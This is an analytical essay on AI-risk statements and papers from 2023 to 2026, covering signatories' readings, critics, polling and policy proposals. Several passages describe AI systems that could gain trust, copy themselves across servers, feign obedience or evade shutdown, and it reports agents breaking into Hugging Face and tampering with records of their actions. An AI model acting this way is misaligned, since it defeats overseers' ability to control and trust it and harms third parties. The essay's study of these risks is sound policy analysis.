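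The drafters also left out any mention of timing, so the statement doesn't specify whether the risk comes from current or future AI systems. The Center's press release, however, referred to "advanced, future AI systems", and Hendrycks told O'Brien that nobody was saying GPT-4 or ChatGPT caused this sort of concern.

**"Mitigating"** a risk means reducing it, which covers both a company testing its models before release and a government shutting that company down.

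The drafters wrote that reducing the risk **"should be a global priority"** without specifying who should act, at what cost, or how the risk ranks against other priorities. It could be one of many, and on a loose reading a government could satisfy the signatories by opening a small office. Lazar and colleagues read the term more strictly and said that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. By that definition, the signatories were making a very strong claim.

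"Alongside" is the most ambiguous of the statement's 22 words. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety) distinguishes three readings: that AI is just as important as pandemics and nuclear war, that it is in roughly the same class, or that it is merely one item in a general portfolio of risks. The Center chose a reading close to equality and headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose wrote "on a par with". A signatory who held the portfolio reading would have had some reason to object to both phrases.

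Even if "alongside" pandemics means "equal to" pandemics, the statement could mean that the two risks are equally dangerous or only that they deserve equal effort. If governments neglect pandemics, equal effort might be very little.

The statement compares AI to risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war" but doesn't mention climate change. Lazar and colleagues noted this on the day of publication, and members of the public often brought it up when Rethink Priorities asked why they disagreed with the statement. The words "such as" make the two risks examples, so climate scientists had no logical reason to refuse to sign, and one of them, Robock, did sign. The drafters may have left out climate change because it is politically divisive in the United States, or because fewer people expect it to kill everyone. If they hoped to avoid controversy, they only partly succeeded.

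### Bruce Schneier and the fifth word

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement but did not think that AI posed a risk of human extinction. On 1 June, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he was surprised by newspaper reports that experts had warned of extinction. He thought AI posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, which to him meant something to take seriously without panicking, and he wrote that this "is what I thought the statement said".

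Schneier explained that he had given a talk at a security conference that April about humanity becoming too powerful for its systems of governance, in which he mentioned AI together with the internet, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons. The talk was on his mind when he received the sentence. He grouped pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI together and decided that society could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he considered "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison.

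"Extinction" is the fifth word of the text.

Schneier evidently held this view well before he signed the statement and it made headlines. He quoted his 2018 book, in which he wrote that he was less worried about AI and regarded fear of it as "a mirror of our own society". He does worry about catastrophes, mainly because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to what he calls class breaks, where one flaw lets an attacker defeat every system of the same kind.

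Schneier signed because he misread the statement, which is different from the disagreements Hendrycks had planned for. The drafters deliberately worded the statement so that people with different mechanisms and remedies in mind could sign it, but signing still meant agreeing that extinction was a risk. Shortening a text removes claims that people might reject, but they can still overlook the claims that remain.

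Hendrycks was telling journalists the reverse. Vincent reports in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that Hendrycks wrote to the Australian broadcaster ABC that "AI poses serious risks of human extinction" and that the public deserved to know what was at stake. Of the two, Hendrycks was clearly closer to the wording. Still, journalists who took the list as several hundred endorsements of his claim were wrong about at least one name. Nobody knows how many others there were, since most people who make this sort of mistake probably don't report it publicly.

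Schneier's last comment on the affair was that he should learn not to sign group statements.

### What other signatories had in mind

Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* summarised an email to CBS MoneyWatch in which Hendrycks described "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI". People might use AI to create bioweapons deadlier than any natural pandemic, or to spread dangerous misinformation around the world. Humanity might also come to depend on AI so heavily that it could no longer shut it down, and so lose control of its own future.

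That list mixes misuse with loss of control, as one would expect from somebody who wanted both camps to sign. The pathways it lists lead to "societal-scale" harm, which is a broader category than extinction. Misinformation can do enormous damage, but it is hard to see how it would kill everyone unless it led to something like a nuclear war.

Krueger was just as open-minded about mechanisms in 2023. He told O'Brien that he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk" and that things could go badly in many ways. He singled out extinction by AI systems that get out of control because it had historically been the most controversial risk. This suggests one reason the statement used the word "extinction". If the aim was to break a taboo, the organisers had to name what people were afraid to say, even if that lost them some signatures. "Catastrophe" would have suited Schneier and probably many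 others, so the text is not quite lowest-common-denominator wording.

By 2026 Krueger was far more specific. He told the Canadian parliamentarians that developers can instil goals in an AI system only approximately, and that even a small error might lead a superintelligent system to take the resources people need to survive. He also described a slower route to extinction, which he and his co-authors call gradual disempowerment, and explained it to Mattila at length. He argues that companies that let AI make their decisions will beat companies that insist on human judgement. Governments and job seekers face the same pressure, so everyone hands over a little more control to keep up. In the end many successful firms may be producing and consuming things for one another, with no humans left alive.

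This can happen without any system rebelling. Krueger thinks that many of his colleagues frame the danger too technically and that its source is more likely to be social. Making AI follow its developer's wishes would remove much of the danger of rebellion, but it would not by itself remove much of this danger, because the developer may simply want to make money.

Krueger (2026) wrote in January that the main thing to do was impose an international ban on developing more powerful AI, because other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He urged the Canadian committee to support immediate action "to slow or pause AI development internationally". To make that possible, he would get rid of advanced AI chips, the factories that produce them and the giant data centres, but leave consumer electronics alone. He argues that this is feasible because so few companies and places are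 involved in making the chips.

None of this proves what Krueger wanted in May 2023. In the interviews he says his worry about social causes goes back to before 2012. But the proposal to remove the chips may well be newer, since he says he had hoped for more from governments after the statement and thinks they have since failed to act.

The table puts these accounts next to those of six other signatories. Schneier, Hendrycks, McKibben and, in 2023, Krueger were talking about the 22-word sentence. Altman was talking about regulation in the weeks before it appeared, and Hinton, Russell, Barto and Isola were talking about the pause or the letter that demanded it. The rows for these five therefore show what they thought at around that time, not how they interpreted the sentence.

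| Signatory | Date | Mechanism | Remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Schneier, security expert | 1 June 2023 | Hacking and bad incentives; not extinction | As much effort as for future pandemics | Schneier |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | May 2023 | Bioweapons, misinformation, dependence that ends in loss of control | Global coordination; avoiding an AI arms race | Bova; Vincent |
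| David Krueger, computer scientist | 30 May 2023 | "A lot of different ways", above all systems that get out of control | None given | O'Brien |
| David Krueger | 2026 | Rogue AI or gradual disempowerment | International ban on more powerful AI; no advanced AI chips | Krueger; Mattila |
| Bill McKibben, climate writer | 30 May 2023 | None given | To "think this one through before it's all a done deal" | O'Brien |
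| Sam Altman, OpenAI | May 2023 | None given: it could "go quite wrong" | Licences for makers of large models; an international agency; more research | Roose |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | May 2023 | None given | Continued development, with comparable resources for safety | Fortune |
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist | 2023 | None given: technology is moving faster than government | A pause in releases while regulation catches up | World Economic Forum |
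| Andrew Barto, computer scientist | Spring 2023 | Systems reach their goals in ways the designer did not foresee | Strong rules for industry, freedom for research | MIT students' interviews |
| Phillip Isola, computer scientist | Spring 2023 | Weapons | Controls as tight as those on nuclear and biological weapons | MIT students' interviews |

These are nine people out of several hundred, and people who explain themselves in public may be unusual, so percentages calculated from them would not be reliable. But the remedies they favour differ widely. Altman wanted a licence for companies like his, Hinton thought development should go on, and Krueger now wants to dismantle the hardware that OpenAI depends on. All three positions are consistent with the sentence they signed.

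McKibben, who had warned the public about global warming in 1989, told O'Brien that after the failure to heed early warnings about the climate, it would be smart to think about this risk in time. That reason has little to do with the details of AI, and someone can reasonably sign for it without having any mechanism of harm in mind. Anyone who counts his signature as an expert's vote for a particular theory of AI risk is overinterpreting it.

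Others thought the statement proposed a remedy. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture in London, told ABC that the statement showed it was now common knowledge that the threats were real. That is close to what the organisers had hoped for. He also said that people in the industry had explicitly said they wanted regulation. The 22-word statement doesn't mention regulation, though Altman had called for it in the Senate that month.

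### The critics

The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, who studies the effects of AI, published a reply on the same day as the statement. They mainly argued that if the signatories believe existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should call for eliminating the systems instead of trying to make them safe. If the signatories don't believe this, they argued, the danger is some way off and the harms AI is already doing should come first.

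They suspected that most signatories held the second position and thought runaway AI would need a major scientific advance that nobody could predict. They presented this as their opinion and had no survey to support it. Schneier, at least, quoted the passage and agreed with it.

The argument is neat but leaves out a danger that is ten years away and takes ten years to prepare for. Such a danger is urgent now, even though nobody needs to switch anything off immediately. Hendrycks had this in mind when he told O'Brien about the nuclear scientists of the 1930s, who warned people to be careful although "we haven't quite developed the bomb yet". The critics would reply that nobody can usefully prepare for an advance they can't foresee, and that working on present harms is the best practice available. Both points have some force, and which is stronger depends on how soon the systems arrive. Krueger,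 who in 2026 expected superhuman AI within about four years, has more or less accepted the demand that Lazar and colleagues thought would embarrass the signatories.

Lazar and colleagues also argued that people are the more likely culprits, because a "rogue human" with help from AI could do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and much earlier. This is a good objection to the statement if "from AI" excludes misuse. But Hendrycks put bioweapons on his own list, so on his reading he and the critics agreed about the danger and disagreed about whether the text covered it. The drafters could have settled this with a few more words, though they might have lost some signatures.

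Their sharpest complaint was about the signatories who ran AI companies. They argued that a technology's greatest risks usually come from people who use it to gather wealth and power, and that these executives were best placed to do that. They accused the executives of proposing rules that would strengthen their own position, and compared them to people who want to profit from bringing us fire and also be trusted as the firefighters.

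The suspicion had some basis. Altman supported government licences, which can keep newcomers out of a market. Yet when the European Union proposed its own rules, he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe, as DW reported, and then partly withdrew the threat. He apparently preferred some kinds of regulation to others. That doesn't make his fear of AI insincere, and the accusation hardly fits the many professors on the list, who had no AI company to protect. It also concerns the executives' other proposals, since the statement proposed no rules.

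A week after the statement, Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist and teacher of machine learning, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected Hinton and Bengio but did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction. He accepted that AI brings bias, inaccurate output, lost jobs and concentrated power, but thought these harms were small compared with its benefits in fields such as health care, education and road safety. He promised to keep an open mind and to speak with people who could explain the danger to him.

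Ng was puzzled because the statement left out the mechanism. He could see from it that eminent colleagues were worried, but not why, so he had no argument to examine. The names may persuade readers who trust the signatories, but someone like Ng, who knows the field as well as most of them, needs the reasoning.

Ng also passed on other people's arguments. The linguist Emily Bender regarded talk of doom as a distraction from discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. The journalist Matteo Wong called it a decoy, and Ng added that regulators who worry about AI launching nuclear weapons on its own are not spending that time on privacy or antitrust law. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that a moral panic greets every new technology, and Ng mentioned old fears that lifts would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies.

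The history of false alarms is worth remembering, but a list of panics that came to nothing leaves out the warnings that were right, such as the one about climate change, on which McKibben had spent his career. We can't learn much about AI from either climate change or brain fever, and choosing between the two comparisons would require looking at the mechanism again.

Hendrycks replied to the charge of distraction by saying there was no reason society couldn't manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI products while starting to address possible catastrophes. He is right in principle, since governments regulate both food hygiene and nuclear reactors, but the critics' claim was about practice, where ministers and journalists have limited time. An essay in Noema made the critics' case about surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI, and argued that work on these present problems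 could also help against the long-term ones. If so, the two sides might agree on much of what to do next. Neither Hendrycks nor the critics offered evidence about whether attention to extinction had reduced attention to anything else.

Narayanan later co-wrote a longer sceptical case, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. It recommends resilience as the general approach to catastrophic risks, and warns that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is an ordinary technology. This is an argument against the sort of remedy Krueger wants, but much less clearly one against the statement itself, since making society more resilient also mitigates risk.

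### Why some members of the public disagreed

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, showed the exact sentence to 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after its release. It recruited them through an online panel and weighted the results to match the US population. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the sentence and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% against.

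The same people were not especially frightened of AI. An estimated 68% worried only a little, if at all, about its negative effects in their daily lives. When asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, half gave a figure below about 15%, and the most common answer was around 1%. A minority with very high estimates raised the average to 26%. About 13% said there was no chance.

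A majority of the public was willing to make reducing the risk of extinction a priority although many thought extinction unlikely, a position the statement's wording allows. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support specific policies, and that some might support a policy while rejecting the comparison with nuclear war.

For *Why some people disagree*, Rethink Priorities recruited a new sample of 1,101 Americans from the same panel, showed them the sentence and asked them to explain their answer. The researchers then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed. One explanation could count under several themes:

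| Theme | Share of the 342 who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% (two people) |

The most common objection was to the same comparison that had reassured Schneier. "It's not nuclear war bad", one person wrote. Others thought it extreme to mention AI together with pandemics, or named climate change as the nearer danger. These people had evidently read "alongside" as meaning that the risks were equal. Some of them might have accepted the portfolio reading, and a few said that AI was worth considering, just not to that extent.

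Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3% to 27.8%). Rethink Priorities suggested that this made sense because so many of the answers mentioned climate change or other progressive causes, but it had not predicted the difference and wanted a larger study to confirm it.

Many people who said "not yet" seemed to think it obvious that a danger that doesn't exist yet needs no attention now. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take down a text message reliably. The organisers' answer, that preparations would take time, appeared in interviews and the press release but not in the statement itself.

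The study's sample was not weighted to represent the country, so its share of dissenters, about 31%, cannot reliably be compared with the 26% in the earlier poll. Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse the explanations of people who agreed, which would have been the most useful ones to compare with the signatories' reasons. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion, so respondents may have thought of some of their reasons afterwards.

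One respondent wrote that AI did not pose an extinction risk but that people should use it carefully and monitor it. As far as it goes, that is also Schneier's position in his blog post. The respondent disagreed with the statement because of the word "extinction", while Schneier signed it because of its comparison with other risks.

Some campaigners have since concluded that extinction is the wrong message for a general audience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that telling people directly about the most severe risks will not build the civil society movement needed to demand action. This would be a serious failing if the statement had been meant to mobilise the public, but its organisers mainly wanted to make it easier for experts to speak up. After 30 May, those experts could at least point to the list of signatories.

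## The 2024 Science paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress"

In October 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement, 24 researchers published a paper that covered much of what the statement left out. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) described how AI might come to do catastrophic harm, how much companies should spend to prevent it, and what governments should do. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024, with 25 authors, under the title "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress".

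Krueger, who initiated the Statement on AI Risk, co-wrote the paper, and the *Science* version cites that statement as its first reference. Comparing the two can show what some of the same people would say when they needed agreement from two dozen colleagues instead of several hundred.

### Authors instead of signatories

Three authors had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science: Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Most of the others were also computer scientists, but the list included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before the final version appeared. Four authors worked at Chinese universities. The University of Oxford (2024) said it was the first time such a large, international group of experts had agreed on priorities for policymakers.

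Jan Brauner of Oxford and Sören Mindermann, then at Bengio's institute Mila, are listed last, with asterisks beside their names, and probably did much of the organising. In a comment under an online copy of the preprint, a co-author whom readers addressed as JanB, evidently Brauner, said he liked that top academics from both the West and China had written it, "with no participation from industry". He also called it the first joint expert statement on what governments and companies should do, apart from pausing. That slightly overstates its novelty, since the pause letter also listed policies, including audits and liability, though in much less detail.

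Earlier that October, four of the paper's authors (Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua) had convened Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park in England, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The scientists jointly called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI. Such contacts may explain how the paper's short author list came to include both Chinese and Western researchers.

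Journalists mistook the preprint for another open letter. The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) called the authors "signatories". TIME made the same mistake in a story by Henshall, then corrected it: "It is a paper, not an open letter."

That correction affects what the names mean. Scientific journals usually require authors to contribute to the work, approve the final text and take responsibility for its contents. Moshe Vardi could sign the pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line, and Bruce Schneier could overlook the word "extinction" in a sentence he signed. An author would find it much harder to justify doing either.

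Authors also have to declare their interests. Krueger declared his work for the British government's AI taskforce and his seat on the board of the Center for AI Policy, a non-profit. Hadfield declared that she had advised OpenAI until 2023, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz declared that he was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. So by "industry" Brauner must have meant the labs that build the most advanced general models.

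Even so, some of the 25 authors may not have believed every sentence. Bengio and colleagues call their text a "consensus paper", and writing by consensus involves compromise. It is also a four-page policy article, not a report of new experiments, so reviewers had no data to check. But an author who dislikes a phrase can argue for a different one before publication, whereas most signatories of a joint statement can only accept or reject the text.

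### The argument, step by step

Bengio and colleagues begin by noting that companies are racing to build general systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, and have the cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. AI already helps with programming and data collection, which speeds up AI development. They see "no fundamental reason" for progress to stop at the human level, and conclude that we must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical domains "within this decade or the next".

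The forecast is looser than it sounds, because it covers every year until the end of the 2030s. One author who expected such systems in 2027 and another who expected them in 2038 could both accept it without compromising.

The paper next discusses autonomy. Companies want systems that can plan, act in the world and pursue goals. Malicious people might give these systems harmful goals deliberately, and well-meaning developers might do so by accident, because nobody knows how to make AI reliably follow complex human values. The *Science* version explains the accidental case in more detail. The reward used in training rarely captures everything the developer wants, and the training data never cover every situation the system will meet. For example, a system rewarded for closing customers' complaints might learn to close them without solving the customers' problems.

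A capable system with the wrong goal could then become impossible to stop. It might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms have done for decades. Companies, governments and armies might also hand over control without any scheming by the AI, because those that insist on checking its every decision could lose to competitors that don't. Krueger later developed this idea into what he calls gradual disempowerment.

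"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" names many harms, including social injustice, terrorism, automated warfare, mass manipulation and pervasive surveillance, and notes that some of these are worse if a few powerful actors own the technology. The list ends with a large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity".

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" covers misuse, loss of control, accident and concentration of power. It doesn't rank them by likelihood, but it describes loss of control at much greater length than the others and treats it as the step after which the other harms could escalate.

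The remedies begin with research. The preprint lists five problems:

- Oversight and honesty: more capable systems are better at exploiting weaknesses in testing, for instance by giving false but convincing answers.
- Robustness: systems behave unpredictably in situations they did not meet in training.
- Interpretability: researchers cannot yet see why a large model decides what it does, and mostly have to test it by trial and error.
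- Risk evaluation: developers discover some dangerous abilities only during training or long after release.
- New kinds of failure: future systems might learn to feign obedience or get round a shutdown mechanism.

To pay for this work, Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to what the companies spend on capabilities. A third is only half of the remaining two-thirds, though some of any budget probably goes to neither safety nor capabilities. A bigger problem is that they don't define what counts toward the third. A company could include its spam filters, or the training that makes a chatbot polite, and get much closer to a third without funding work on any of the five problems. Still, reporters can hold a company to this figure, whereas the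 pause letter's request for public funding of safety research included no amount.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" recommends stricter governance for more dangerous AI systems. For the most advanced systems, it says regulators should require model registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and monitoring of supercomputer use. Regulators should also be able to test these systems before release for abilities such as hacking or helping people obtain pandemic pathogens. Small and predictable models should be exempt from most of the paperwork. Developers should be legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

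"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argues that governments must be prepared to license or pause the development of future systems that could escape human control, and to require security that would keep out even state-backed hackers. Until there are laws, it argues, companies should publish "if-then" commitments. A company might promise, for example, that if a model can break into well-defended networks by itself, the company will not release it until certain protections are in place.

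### Where the authors commit themselves

Bengio and colleagues describe the present without hedging: no one knows how to align AI reliably, governments lack the institutions to prevent misuse, and humanity spends far less on safety than on making AI more powerful. They use "may" and "could" for nearly all their claims about the future. AI systems "could" gain human trust, humans "may" irreversibly lose control, and the result "could" be extinction. They use "should" and "must" for the remedies.

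A paper can reasonably call for precautions against an uncertain danger without predicting that it will happen. But without such a prediction, an author who thought extinction very unlikely had no sentence to object to, and neither did a signatory of the 22-word statement who thought the same.

Even some of the firm remedies are weaker than they look. Governments "must be prepared to license" the most capable systems, which commits an author to the view that governments should prepare for licensing, but not that they should issue any licences. The authors list licences, pauses, access controls and information security in the same sentence, without choosing between them or saying which worrying capabilities would call for a pause. A government could draft the registration scheme from the text fairly quickly, but it would have to settle most of the important details of a pause rule itself.

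### From the preprint to *Science*

Texts often get weaker as more people have to approve them. This one gained an author, Trevor Darrell of Berkeley, and became more demanding.

| Subject | Preprint, October 2023 | *Science*, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | In 2019 the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten | Companies are turning to autonomous, general systems |
| Agreement among researchers | Not discussed | A "lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them |
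| Speed of progress | Companies can afford far larger training runs | The same, plus yearly growth rates for training spending, chips and algorithms |
| Research agenda | Five problems | A longer list, and a warning that research may not solve them in time |
| Share of budgets for safety | At least one-third | Unchanged |
| Strict rules | Safety standards that depend on capabilities | Policies that start automatically at capability milestones, and relax if progress slows |
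| Proof of safety | Regulators test for dangerous capabilities | Developers must also make the case that their system is safe |
| Most capable systems | Governments must be prepared to license or pause development | Governments must be prepared to license it, limit the systems' autonomy, or halt development and deployment |

The most important addition is the automatic triggers. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" says they are meant to be politically feasible even though people disagree about how soon powerful AI will arrive. People who expect slow progress can accept a severe rule that starts at a distant milestone because they think it won't apply for decades, and people who expect fast progress can accept it because they think it will apply soon. The Statement on AI Risk had dealt with the same disagreement by leaving out the date. A trigger also needs no date, but it gives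 a government something to enact, provided somebody can measure reliably when AI has reached the milestone.

Safety cases are the other large addition. In a safety case, the developer has to present a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use, so the burden of proof no longer falls on the regulator. The references point to the idea's origins, including guidance on safety cases for air navigation and medical infusion pumps, and a March 2024 paper on AI safety cases that Krueger co-wrote.

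The preprint of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" said that no comparable governance frameworks were in place for AI. Within weeks, the White House issued an executive order on AI and governments signed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit. The European Union later finished its AI Act. The *Science* version cites all three, which explains why it softened the claim and credits governments with promising first steps that fall short.

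It is less clear why "pause" became "halt". The authors may have avoided "pause" because the pause letter had made the word contentious, but that is a guess. If anything, "halt" is the harsher demand, because it doesn't suggest that work will resume.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is a consensus paper, yet it oddly begins by admitting a "lack of consensus" among researchers in general. The phrase also fits the paper's own method, since its co-authors could recommend safety cases and automatic triggers together without first agreeing on whether terrorists or runaway software were the greater danger. Stix and Maas recommended this kind of agreement, and much of what the co-authors agreed on is specific enough to pass their test against vagueness.

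### What the authors have said since

Krueger now wants an international ban on more powerful AI, which goes far beyond the *Science* version's request that governments be ready to halt exceptionally capable systems if they saw worrying abilities. His account of how AI could cause harm has changed less, since the preprint already included a short version of gradual disempowerment.

Russell was blunter than his own paper on the day the preprint came out. The Guardian's *AI ‘Godfathers’: Tech Development ‘Utterly Reckless’ Without Checks* (2023) named him as one of the experts behind the proposals, and quoted a co-author who called it "utterly reckless" to pursue ever more powerful AI before understanding how to make it safe. Taken literally, this means making AI safe before making it more powerful, whereas the preprint proposed that companies fund both at the same time.

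Fortune (2024) reported that Bengio, Hinton and Yao were among the scientists who urged governments to act in September 2024. Among other things, the scientists proposed global AI safety and verification funds, financed by governments, philanthropists and companies, to sponsor independent research into technical checks on AI. This proposal adds to the one-third demand, which would have left most of the money and the choice of projects with the companies. Bengio, Hinton and Russell also supported California's Senate Bill 1047 that summer.

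Several authors have since focused on AI that improves AI, which took up only a sentence or two in 2023. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists Bengio, Hinton and Yao among those who have warned that autonomous replication and improvement could threaten humanity's existence. In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line against AI that can improve itself or other AI without people's explicit approval and help.

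Mindermann co-wrote a follow-up, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which recommends four minimum safeguards. He and his co-authors noted that nobody had established what would count as meaningful human approval. For example, a manager who clicks "yes" on a plan nobody has read has approved it in some sense.

Dawn Song of Berkeley told the Wall Street Journal that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents because human ability alone is not enough, according to the South Korean article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026). By itself, this is a more modest remedy than those in the *Science* paper, and it depends on solving the first problem on the preprint's research list, which is that capable systems are good at exploiting weak oversight.

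Krueger and Russell have gone beyond the paper, while the others have mostly added detail to parts of it. Seven of the 25 authors joined another long paper in September 2026, this time with people from the leading AI laboratories.

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on 28 September 2026. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration in which AI drives its own progress, so that advances that would have taken years take months or less. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Song and Mindermann from the *Science* paper, along with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Andrew Barto, whom the MIT students had interviewed about the pause letter, is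 also an author.

The authors stress that they speak for themselves and not for their employers, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026). Some have more than one employer. The author list gives Song's affiliation as Berkeley, while Qubit introduces her as a vice-president for AI research at Meta.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over more of AI research and build better systems, which can then do still more of it. Once AI matches human experts at this work, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ today.

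Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends largely on the returns to research effort, *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. With an *r* of 1.5, doubling the total effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work but takes only about 70% of the time, and each later one is faster still. With an *r* of 0.8, the workforce grows only 1.7-fold while the work doubles, so progress gradually slows down.

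Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

They admit that a lot could get in the way. Some tasks may resist automation, training runs take months, and useful data may run short. A shortage of computing power is probably the most serious obstacle. Nobody knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, but if they do, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion.

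### How near they say it is

Chan and colleagues discuss two events that are easy to confuse. One is the automation of AI research. They write in the abstract that AI is "on track to automate most AI R&D work" in the next few years and may eventually automate all of it. In the body they are more careful, writing that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

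The other event is the explosion itself. They write that the productivity gains from automation "have not yet reached the threshold" for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching that threshold". For this they cite a single economics paper from July 2026. In the conclusion they say that automation "might soon trigger" an explosion, but they give no date or probability.

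The press made the turning point sound nearer or more certain:

- 정 reported the researchers' view that AI could automate most months-long research projects within two years, without the words "some" and "tentative".
- "Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself, ran the headline on the Axios story by Olson (2026). The authors had written that the window may close once an intelligence explosion begins, which is a later point. By their own account AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it.
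- Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, used the same phrase as a headline with no condition at all.
- 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, put the five weeks in the headline, although the figure depends on full automation and on the absence of other bottlenecks.

Hinton put it more mildly in a post on 3 October, which 董 describes. He said that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon.

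*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress will speed up or level off. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of AI laboratories.

### Wording that laboratories and universities could share

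A paper with authors from both groups therefore had to satisfy people who probably started from different expectations. Chan and colleagues did this partly by claiming little about how likely an explosion is. They argue that there is a coherent path to one and that the evidence is consistent with it, but they label much of that evidence as mixed, indirect or missing. A sceptical professor and an executive who expects an explosion in 2028 can both easily agree to that.

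Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, put his name to an embarrassing passage about his own company's agents. During a test, roughly 1,200 of them coordinated on a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Chan and colleagues use the episode to illustrate how people could lose control of AI. They add that the worst outcome could be "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", and one of their two references for this is the *Science* paper. OpenAI had no author on the *Science* paper, but its chief scientist has now endorsed nearly the same phrase about extinction, preceded by "could potentially".

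"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" compromises most on remedies. It says firmly that policymakers should urgently find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to constrain an explosion, and prepare society for one. But it says only that governments "should consider" almost every specific measure, including mandatory reporting, outside auditors inside the companies, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. It adds that governments should weigh the costs of delayed progress and the danger that a government might slow down every company except its favourite.

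The later paper by Chan and colleagues leaves out three of the main demands from the *Science* paper: the one-third share of budgets, legal liability and licences. Bengio and colleagues had asked companies to pay for safety research, whereas Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage it with tax incentives, prizes and computing time. The company authors may well be the reason for these differences. But the later paper is about one mechanism rather than AI risk in general, and leaving out the demands doesn't necessarily mean withdrawing them.

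Chan and colleagues put transparency first, which was also the easiest measure to agree on. Nearly all of Field's interviewees favoured it, but they were split on whether regulators should set red lines. Chan and colleagues don't repeat the 2024 red line against AI that improves AI without human approval and assistance. They note that by August 2026 Anthropic's systems were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. A strict version of that red line would therefore probably have required Anthropic, one author's company, to change how it works.

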